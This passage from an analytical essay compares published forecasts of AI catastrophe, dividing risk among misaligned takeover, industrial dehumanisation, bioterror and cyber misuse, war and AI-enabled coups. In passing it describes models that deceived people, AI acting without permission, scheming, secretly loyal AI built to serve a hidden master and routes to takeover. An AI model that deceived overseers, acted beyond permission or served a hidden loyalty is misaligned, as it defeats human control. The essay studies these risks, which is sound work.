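In April 2023, Christiano put slightly more risk on other dangers than on misaligned takeover. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, put a larger share on other dangers than Christiano did in October 2024, as did the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Scott Alexander, who published *My AI Opinions* on 11 June 2026, belongs in this group only if "misaligned" means an AI that wants to get rid of humanity.

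| Author | Misaligned AI | Everything else | Total | Share from misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% | 24% | 46% | 48% |
| Critch | 35% | 50% | 85% | 41% |
| Alexander | 20% | 24% | 44% | 45% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | about 8% | about 10.6% | about 25% |

The totals don't all cover the same outcome, since Critch counts only extinction while the others include futures that people survive. Still, his row shows that someone can give a very high total without putting most of the risk on takeover. Soares's 77% for takeover leaves little room for anything else, but Critch's total is even higher than 77% and he gives takeover less than half.

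### How Christiano reaches 46%

Christiano wrote his post after people misread numbers he had given on a podcast. He answered several versions of the question in one place, including how likely humanity is to have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. His answer was 46%, made up as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the total |
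|---|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% | 33% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% | 15% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 20% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | 33% |

The first two rows both cover misaligned takeover. The first is for takeover before human mental work is basically obsolete, and the second is for later failures.

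The other 24 points come from several sources. War and terrorism usually fall under misuse, and a permanent dystopia, one of Christiano's examples for the last row, could be power concentration. His other examples for that row, people driving themselves crazy and making unwise commitments, have no obvious place in a four-way division. He gives little argument for these numbers. The reader who put takeover at 24% disagreed with him mostly about this part, because that reader thought derailing the world would take active effort. Christiano evidently thinks very fast change could derail it without an adversary.

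Takeover's share is close enough to half that changing one assumption could push it above half. The 9 points in the third row are for disasters that kill more than half of all people, and Christiano later acknowledged that he had treated this as roughly the same as extinction. But the survivors of a war that killed 60% of humanity might rebuild. If humanity recovered from half of these disasters, the total would fall to 41.5% and takeover's share would rise to 53%.

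Another reader objected to the last row, arguing that a dictatorship under one immortal ruler would be terrible, but that whether it lasted forever would depend on the ruler's psychology. Even a thousand years of misery, on this view, could end in a good future. Removing such cases would also raise takeover's share. The share also rises if only futures in which most people die are counted. Christiano put the probability of those futures at 20%, and takeover accounts for 11 of those 20 points, or 55%.

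A third reader wondered whether "AI risk" was the right name for the 46%, because most of it did not seem to come from AI. Christiano's wording allows this doubt, since his last row covers mistakes made "during a period of accelerated technological change", and AI might only speed up that change. These cases still count toward total AI risk, which was defined at the start to include catastrophes that AI leads to by any route. Someone who counted only what AI systems do by themselves would put nearly all of the risk on takeover.

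### A share after prevention

Christiano's estimates already allow for what people will do to prevent each outcome. If nobody tried to avoid takeover, he would raise the 15% in the first row to about 50%, though he found "no effort" hard to define. That would leave less probability for the other three rows. Shrinking them in proportion gives a total of about 68%, with takeover making up 79% of it.

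Takeover makes up less than half of the risk in Christiano's estimate, partly because he expects people to work on the problem. The published percentage doesn't show whether a danger's share is small because it was never very likely or because he expects people to deal with most of it.

He was also unusually undecided about how hard the problem is. He said he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and had little sympathy for confidence either way. His open questions included whether AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers, whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly, and how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. If it did a lot of useful work before then, people would have more help with alignment.

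### His warning about the numbers

Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. Only the 15% for systems that humans build had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring even to that figure, and he "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else". The other figures account for 31 of the 46 points, including all the risk outside takeover.

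Christiano's balance between takeover and other dangers was fairly steady, however. In an earlier comment on Evan Hubinger's estimates, he put the risk from misalignment at about 20% this century and total existential risk from AI at about 40%, so misalignment made up about half the total. He put the misalignment risk before AI systems are "in the driver's seat" at 10% to 20%, a range that includes the later 15%, and said his estimates had ranged from 5% to 25% over the years.

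Other people have sometimes reported only Christiano's takeover figure. In March 2023, Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* compared how worried various people were and listed "10 - 20%" for Christiano, which is close to his takeover figure and well below his total.

### Christiano's newer figures cover only takeover

Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has become much more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that by September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Two months later, speaking as a private citizen in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about 1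 in 3 if developers don't slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

The 10% for a single year is nearly half of the 22% he gave in 2023 for takeover at any time. He has not published a new total. If the other 24 points stayed the same, any takeover estimate above 24% would make up more than half of his total, and it seems likely that his estimate is now that high. But faster progress could also make war and unwise commitments more likely, so nobody can work out takeover's current share of his total, and the 48% is best quoted with its date.

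People are already changing the new figures as they repeat them. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said that developing AI as fast as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes this accurately but opens by presenting a coin toss as perhaps the best odds available for the next year or so. Christiano's one-year figure in the lecture was about 20%, which covered both people left "dead or enslaved" by misaligned AI and people whose lives it disrupted through collateral damage. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) keeps the condition about speed but changes the coin flip to a 50% chance that "things end disastrously", which a reader could take for the total risk from AI.

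### Critch's economy without people

Critch puts a 35% probability on humanity losing control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. He puts another 50% on a slower process he calls industrial dehumanisation, and the remaining 15% on survival.

In the slower process, AI systems take over one industry after another until the automated industries can sustain each other. For example, an automated mine could sell metal to an automated robot factory and buy robots in return, so neither would need human workers or customers. Competition favours these businesses, while those that serve people, such as farms, hospitals and schools, lose resources. People eventually die from pollution, shortages, armed conflict or all three.

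Critch thinks some people will accept this process because they see machines as humanity's rightful successors or care more about some other goal than about human survival. He calls this attitude successionism. He expects 1% to 10% of people to go along with the process and gain power through it until machines replace them as well. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, because successionists could still give orders to obedient AI.

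After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. That is surprising if true, but saying so in conversation is very different from helping to cause extinction, and the people who talk to Critch about human extinction may not be typical developers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of influence that could happen even if nobody wanted it. Critch's version is narrower because it ends in everyone's death. His 85% therefore excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose their influence, though many definitions of existential catastrophe include them. Adding those futures would reduce misaligned takeover's share of the risk to below 41%, unless the survivors were living under a misaligned AI.

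### Does the first danger make the second redundant?

A reader objected that Critch's two dangers seemed to need the same technology, since any AI capable of wiping out humanity within a decade would make a slow industrial process unnecessary. The reader also thought that if people kept control of such AI, someone would probably kill everyone quickly with it, deliberately or by accident.

Critch replied that the two figures do not overlap. If humans lose control of AI and it then kills them by building an economy without them, he counts the extinction under loss of control, because nobody could prevent it from that point on. The 50% covers only futures without such a loss of control. He agreed that loss of control would be the more likely cause if everyone were dead by 2035, but his estimate runs to 2050, which leaves time for the slower process of building an economy without humans.

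This settles the arithmetic but doesn't really answer the reader's second point. Critch gives no separate figure for misuse, and it's not obvious why a world full of extremely capable, obedient AI would last long enough for its economy to squeeze people out. His slower process includes deaths from armed conflict, so he may be counting some quick disasters there.

Critch's dates also show that the same beliefs can produce very different shares depending on the years a question covers. He puts 28 of the 35 points for loss of control before 2030, meaning that extinction becomes unavoidable by then, even if people die later. He puts 40 of the other 50 points between 2030 and 2040, which leaves at most 10 before 2030. Loss of control therefore makes up at least 28 ÷ 38, or 74%, of the risk before 2030, but 35 ÷ 85, or 41%, over the whole period.

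Another commenter agreed that the near-term danger was no larger than the slower one. This person thought that overseeing the first powerful systems might be technically easy, and that frightened people would stop AI from rapidly improving itself. Someone else replied that the heads of the big AI companies were eager for AI to do that. Christiano's recent statements favour that reply, and anyone who accepts it should shift some of Critch's risk towards loss of control.

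The slow pace also gives people more chances to intervene. One commenter pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. They might have years to notice the trend, with capable AI to help them agree on what was happening and what to do about it. Critch worries that anyone who held back would lose out to competitors, so he wants worldwide coordination to protect industries that serve people. But a 50% chance of extinction requires such efforts to fail very often, and a small minority's attitudes and a general tendency of markets are weak grounds for expecting that.

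### Alexander's 20% and the other 24 points

Alexander's figures assume that AI becomes impossible to stop. He gives a 20% chance that the first such systems will want to eliminate humanity, which would rise to 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary business incentives encouraged them to. His main reason for the lower number is that AI might solve alignment before it becomes too dangerous. He thinks the least capable AI that could do so might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies for what would amount to centuries of work. If such a system arrives before AI that could defeat humanity, it could make the later systems safe.

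The order is uncertain, though. *My AI Opinions* raises the worry that alignment is partly a philosophical problem, unlike the tasks with clear answers and plentiful data that companies find easiest to train for. But companies are already training AI to do machine learning research, and some of that skill should carry over to alignment. Researchers can also check some alignment work, such as studies of a model's inner workings, without first settling questions of moral philosophy.

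Alexander says less about how the other 24 points divide among partly misaligned AI, abhorrent regimes, bioweapons and nuclear war. As a company approaches superintelligence, its leaders, its government or a faction within that government might be tempted to align the system to themselves. A country about to lose the race might launch a nuclear attack on the likely winner.

He then gives reasons to worry less about several of these dangers. A coup inside a company would need the chief executive, members of the alignment team and security staff to conspire. He compares this to a hospital director persuading doctors to quietly kill his political enemies, which rarely happens. He finds a government coup more frightening, but thinks Americans would have many chances to discover and stop one, and that most successful coups would turn out fine. He also expects companies to train their models very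 thoroughly not to help with bioweapons.

If these arguments are right, coups and bioweapons can't account for many of the 24 points, and more must come from nuclear war and partly misaligned AI. If partly misaligned AI accounted for a third of the 24 points, misaligned AI of both kinds would contribute 28 of the 44 points, or 64%.

### Why Alexander still calls his p(doom) 20%

Despite the 44%, Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20%, which he explains partly by discussing a possible pause in AI development. He sees a 40% chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in time. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 60% would give 12%. He doesn't make that adjustment, partly because pauses are more likely in futures that were already safer and because much of a pause's effect would be to delay the danger. He thinks his true number may be a few points below 20%, but he rounds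 it because people get annoyed at figures like 18%.

None of this explains the other 24 points. The simplest explanation is that he uses "doom" to mean AI wiping out humanity. That would also fit his claim that having an excellent alignment team rather than a mediocre one changes p(doom) by 20 percentage points, since an alignment team can do relatively little about nuclear war.

Alexander's and Christiano's estimates are almost identical when the same parts are compared. Alexander put 20 percentage points on misaligned AI and Christiano put 22, and each put 24 on everything else. Christiano's p(doom) of 46% is more than twice Alexander's 20% because it includes both parts, while Alexander's counts only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog reported Alexander's p(doom) as one in three, which matches neither of Alexander's own figures.

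### Five ways to avoid a takeover

Bentham's Bulldog also uses p(doom) for only part of the risk. He defines his as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and puts it at 2.6%. The figure comes from five things that could prevent this outcome. He estimates how likely each one is to fail, assuming that the others have not worked:

| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails | Product so far |
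|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

The second and third rows affect the estimate most. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who use contraception. Bentham's Bulldog replies that evolution never trained people to avoid contraception, whereas developers can put an AI in many different situations and reward the behaviour they want, much as someone might train a rat with food and electric shocks. He adds that AI systems' written reasoning had shown no sign of planning to take over the world, and that the systems were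 not yet good at hiding their thoughts.

Models deceived people in several incidents that came up in Greenblatt's debate with Patel, which weakens that last argument but doesn't overturn it. The comparison with a rat also has a weakness, because a rat can't plan around its trainer.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If ordinary training and better methods each had a 50% chance of working instead of 70%, the estimate would rise from 2.6% to 7.2%. Bentham's Bulldog himself notes that a 90% chance of failure at each of the five stages gives 59%, and an 80% chance gives about 33%. He calls his 2.6% optimistic compared with the estimates of people who have studied the subject, but still finds it alarming.

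He gives a single figure, "maybe about 8%", for the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in any other way in the near future. Adding this to his figure for misaligned AI gives 10.6%, about a quarter of it from misalignment.

This is the lowest misalignment share of the four, but five separate chances of rescue reduced the misalignment figure, while the 8% is a direct guess. Soares complained that Carlsmith's method of multiplying many steps tends to produce low answers, and if he is right, the same applies to the misalignment figure here. Breaking the 8% into steps might shrink it too, because a would-be dictator would need capable AI, loyal systems, a successful coup and a way to keep power, and each of those could fail. With the 7.2% from the more pessimistic version of the table, misaligned AI's share would rise to 47%.

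Bentham's Bulldog also thinks most of the value humanity could lose will be lost in futures that simply fall short of what was possible, a view close to Greenblatt's view of democratic futures that waste their resources. Counting the worst of those futures as existential catastrophes would further reduce misaligned AI's share of the risk.

### Barak's disaster without a main cause

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, doubts that a bad outcome from AGI would have one main cause. His July 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, discusses how AGI's arrival could go very badly for the United States or for humanity, including through misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a worldwide shift towards authoritarian countries. His guess is a "hot mess", in which many problems combine. He compares this to the First World War, which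 grew out of several structural problems and one immediate trigger. None of the countries involved had intended a four-year global conflict.

He sketches one way it could happen. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers, which increases inequality. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and stops the public release of new models, leaving the best ones to AI companies and national security agencies. Rumours spread about what these models can do, especially after one or two of them act in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and strikes first.

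Barak's views on the separate dangers help explain why he doesn't single one out. He thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though he is less sure about biological weapons. He accepts that current models misbehave, but thinks their failures are usually related to the task. A model may follow an instruction too literally or break a rule to finish, but it doesn't generally pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. He argues that this isn't just a lack of ability, citing an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. A summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, which shows that it could carry out a long plan.

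If Barak is right about these failures, people can have AI systems monitor one another without much fear that the systems will all conspire. He admits that scheming could still appear as models become more capable. He also expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI takes on more AI research, because staying level would require a remarkable coincidence. If it grows, takeover could become the main danger.

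### What combined causes do to a division

Barak gives no probabilities, but his scenario shows how hard it can be to divide risk by cause. Misuse, misaligned behaviour, inequality, secrecy and international rivalry all contribute to the war. Anyone classifying the catastrophe by who started the war would have to choose between the terrorists, the government that panicked and the companies whose products put people out of work, while classifying it by who ends up in control might attribute all of it to power concentration just because one country won.

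The uncertainty about misalignment's share of the risk grows with the proportion of mixed cases. For example, a forecaster might put the total risk at 20%, with 4 points from misaligned takeover alone, 4 from other single causes, and 12 from mixed cases. If misaligned AI plays some part in 8 of those 12 points, its share of the total could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 8 are attributed to it, to 60%, if all of them are.

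She also couldn't use any of these shares to work out how much risk she could remove. If every event in Barak's story was necessary, then preventing the terrorist attack would have prevented the war, and so would better treatment of people who lost their jobs, so each measure could be credited with removing the entire risk.

Barak's standard for a bad outcome is lower than existential catastrophe, which affects how common hot messes would be. Countries recovered from the First World War. For combined problems to ruin humanity's future permanently, something has to stop people from recovering, such as a victorious government with unbeatable AI, or an AI that no longer obeys anyone. A forecaster could therefore estimate separately what starts a catastrophe and what makes it permanent. In Barak's story, economic and political trouble would start the catastrophe, and power concentration might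 make it permanent.

The four itemised estimates all avoid double counting by assigning mixed cases to misaligned AI. Critch does this explicitly by including every fatal loss of control in his 35%, whatever follows it. Christiano counts war and terrorism only where there was no takeover, and Alexander considers other dangers only after assuming that AI doesn't want to eliminate humanity. Bentham's Bulldog likewise gives 8% to "other ways". If a war or a coup started a third of the takeovers in Christiano's estimate, counting those cases under war or coups instead would move about 7 points out of takeover and reduce its share from 48% to 32%.

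## Forecasts of catastrophe from deliberate misuse

Misuse usually gets a small share of existential risk. Safety researchers surveyed in 2020 gave war and misuse 26% between them, and Christiano put 9 of his 46 percentage points of existential risk on disasters such as war and terrorism. Misuse can account for a much larger share of the deaths expected in the next few years. A terrorist needs AI only to make up for skills he lacks, while a misaligned system has to overcome everyone who tries to stop it. AI could therefore help someone kill a great many people well before it could defeat humanity. Those deaths add little to existential risk if the survivors recover.

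### AI-assisted epidemics

The most detailed forecasts are about epidemics. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had gained certain abilities. The table gives the median expert's answers.

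| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and firms that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures removed almost nine tenths of the forecast increase. The forecasts cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so even the baseline doesn't measure misuse alone.

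Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues put almost the same question to 77 forecasters after o3's result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median was again 0.3%, not the 1.5% that o3's result seemed to imply. Many of these forecasters had not been on the first panel, and their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The first panel had probably pictured an AI that could do much more than pass the test. The second group's answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

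Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates expected deaths from epidemics started deliberately by individuals or very small groups. He multiplies the number of people able to make a virus by the fraction who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. In his main scenario, AI gives another 10% of science and engineering graduates the laboratory skills and also helps with planning. Without new safeguards, the annual probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Eleven reviewers gave a median of 8,000 deaths for the same scenario. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt guesses about 100,000 deaths a year if anyone can download a model that significantly helps amateurs.

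Lone attackers account for most of the expected deaths in the next few years only if AI takeover in that time is practically impossible. If a takeover killed half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses it would on average, about 4 billion people would die. An annual takeover risk of 1 in 300,000 would then match Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths. Someone who thinks today's systems lack the ability to take over could believe the risk is lower than that, but Christiano puts it close to 10% for the coming year.

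The least certain part of Righetti's model is how many people want to start an epidemic. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Righetti allows for this by assuming that fewer than one capable person in a million would try in any year. AI would extend the ability to start an epidemic to people who never chose a career in biology, and there is little evidence about how many of them would use it to kill.

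### A trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that simulate the work of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the laboratory work.

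Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger proportion of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The results are consistent with a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

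AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often made mistakes on the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice them.

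Righetti, also one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed a gain of ten percentage points among graduates in his main scenario. The trial found no gain close to that size, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

Forecasters had expected much higher success rates. The median prediction in Parry and colleagues' survey was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimated chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without.

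However, they didn't expect that soon. Their median forecast was that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. These forecasts deserve some caution, since forecasters have already underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work.

### What newer models change

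The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and developers have become more worried about later ones. Opinion had already begun to shift quickly, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*. In December 2024, a review by researchers from several universities and companies concluded that the models available then posed no immediate biological risk. By April 2025, OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorist attacks.

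Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new weapon. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower threshold but, "with some uncertainty", not the higher one. In November, it came to the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

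Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI reaches the higher threshold and also helps attackers find new viruses. Anthropic changed its definition of that threshold in 2026 (Anthropic, *Risk Report*, 2026), so its decisions before and after the change may not be comparable.

A threshold decision is a judgement about what a model could do, and a company may act on it as a precaution. It doesn't contradict the trial, which measured what beginners achieved with older models. Only a similar trial with 2026 models would show whether the help Anthropic describes leads to more finished laboratory work.

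The risk to the public also depends on who can use these abilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. Some people try to get around such restrictions. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of people who hid their location and tried to get Claude to help them make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. People may hide their location just to access a service, so these cases don't prove that anyone was planning an attack.

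### Cyberattacks

Criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, but the forecasts mostly cover financial losses. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert saw a one in four chance of losses of at least $93 billion.

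Losses on that scale come close to the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic, but could consist of millions of separate frauds that threaten nobody's survival. This helps explain why their experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years.

A cyberattack would need to set off something else to cause an existential catastrophe. In one of Martin's fictional scenarios, a computer virus spreads through AI systems in banking, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to money and essential services. The economy collapses and political unrest follows. Even then, people slowly rebuild, though a war during the crisis could have changed the outcome.

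### From mass casualties to existential catastrophe

The epidemics in these forecasts are far smaller than an existential catastrophe. The table assumes a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Event | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest epidemic that counts in the 2025 forecasts | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker | 2.5 million | 0.03% |
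| Top of his 90% range | 10 million | 0.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a global catastrophe | 820 million | 10% |
| Extinction | 8.2 billion | 100% |

The estimated probability of a catastrophe drops steeply as the threshold for counting one rises. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at a million deaths or the equivalent, and they note that forecasters in tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both superforecasters and experts thought biological threats were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

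In newer forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at the 10% level. Their median was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with earlier forecasts of 0.3% and 2% from human experts. These figures cover every way AI could cause the deaths, including takeover. The institute also has the models forecast human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents separately. These separate forecasts are more useful for dividing the risk, though one incident could belong to several categories.

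Misuse's contribution to existential risk is roughly the expected number of mass-casualty events multiplied by the chance that humanity never recovers from one. If Righetti's 1% annual risk lasted for fifty years, the expected number of epidemics would be 0.5. If one epidemic in a thousand permanently ruined humanity's future, misuse would add 0.05 percentage points to total AI risk. If one in ten did, it would add 5 points, almost twice the risk Bentham's Bulldog assigns to misaligned AI. One in ten seems far too high for epidemics of the size Righetti expects, but nobody has data on much larger ones.

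Authors disagree about this step partly because they use different thresholds for severity. Christiano treated disasters that kill more than half of all people as roughly equivalent to extinction, while Alexander's example of a permanent loss is a bioweapon that kills everyone.

Forecasters also disagree about what happens after the first attack. Someone who imagines a single epidemic will expect people to develop vaccines and rebuild. Martin worries that dangerous weapons could become so easy to make that the world stays permanently vulnerable, with new attacks interrupting each recovery. He sees no obvious way for most kinds of social decay to lead to existential catastrophe, but he makes an exception for the spread of such weapons.

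The response to an attack could do more lasting damage than the attack itself. Martin describes governments that have good reasons to introduce surveillance against terrorists but later use it for permanent totalitarian control. Someone certain that no virus could wipe out humanity could therefore still attribute a good deal of existential risk to misuse, if they attribute the outcome to whoever started the crisis.

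### War and use by states

Martin considers war the largest threat from misuse because it has a clear route to massive destruction and many precedents. He rates war as highly severe and moderately plausible, totalitarianism as less plausible than war, and social decay as more plausible but less severe. He based these ratings on first impressions, so they are weak evidence for how the threats rank.

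He describes three ways AI could contribute to a catastrophic war:

- it speeds up weapons development and makes countries feel that the loser of the AI race will lose everything;
- it helps countries build weapons more destructive than nuclear ones;
- automated military systems misjudge a situation or undermine nuclear deterrence, and a conflict escalates though nobody intended it.

Martin's broad definition of misuse covers all three cases, but only the second clearly involves people using AI to cause mass harm. A government that launches nuclear missiles because its rival is about to build superintelligence may not use AI in the attack. If an automated warning system misclassifies a satellite launch as an attack, the cause is closer to an accident than to misuse.

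Published estimates treat war and use by states in several different ways:

| Estimate | Treatment of war and state use |
|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | War and misuse were separate options, but the published 26% combines them |
| Martin | War is a form of misuse |
| Christiano | War and terrorism are examples in the same row |
| Saeri and colleagues | Autonomous weapons are in the same category as bioweapons and cyberattacks |
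| Forecasting Research Institute, harm events | Military systems are separate from deliberate weaponisation |
| Righetti | Attacks by states are excluded |

Whether war counts as misuse can change misuse's share considerably. In the 2020 survey, war and misuse had similar averages, so moving war to its own category would cut misuse's 26% share roughly in half.

Misuse by states is also harder to forecast than misuse by lone attackers. States already have trained scientists and well-equipped laboratories, so a trial with beginners reveals little about what AI adds to a government weapons programme. There is better evidence on state cyberattacks. The RAND Forecasting Initiative cites Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out about 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign with little human help. But according to ASIS International's summary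 of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, data on how states use AI is often classified. The most detailed forecasts of misuse are therefore about individuals and small groups, who have far fewer resources than governments.

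## Power concentration and gradual disempowerment in estimates since 2023

Coups and the gradual loss of human influence have become much more prominent in writing about AI risk since 2023, but this doesn't show that experts now give them a larger share of the total risk. Most of the new probabilities are not estimates of existential risk, and there is almost no evidence that anyone has revised their own earlier estimates to move risk from misaligned takeover to these other sources. Christiano in 2023 and Critch in 2024 also put a lot of weight on risks other than takeover before the two works that drew most of the recent attention were published.

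### How an AI-enabled coup would work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought published *AI-enabled coups* in April 2025. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. In their view, it would make coups easier in three ways:

- Singular loyalty: an institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. For example, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
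- Secret loyalty: someone builds AI systems that seem normal but serve a hidden master, as Dr Reeves does in the report's fictional example.
- Exclusive access: a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to design weapons, hack the army's robots or outmanoeuvre their opponents.

A small group can stage a coup without controlling most of the army. In episode *46* of AXRP, an August 2025 interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so a small group can win by making its victory look certain. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey in 1967. Davidson thinks control of 10% of a country's military AI systems could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing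 during a constitutional crisis.

Presidents and company heads would face different obstacles. A president could demand loyal systems openly and claim a legitimate reason. The head of an AI company already has access to the best systems but would have to keep the systems' loyalty secret, and a new testing method could expose it years later if anyone had kept a copy of the model. Davidson also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, so a company would have to compromise many of them without military reviewers noticing.

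### The parallel with misaligned takeover

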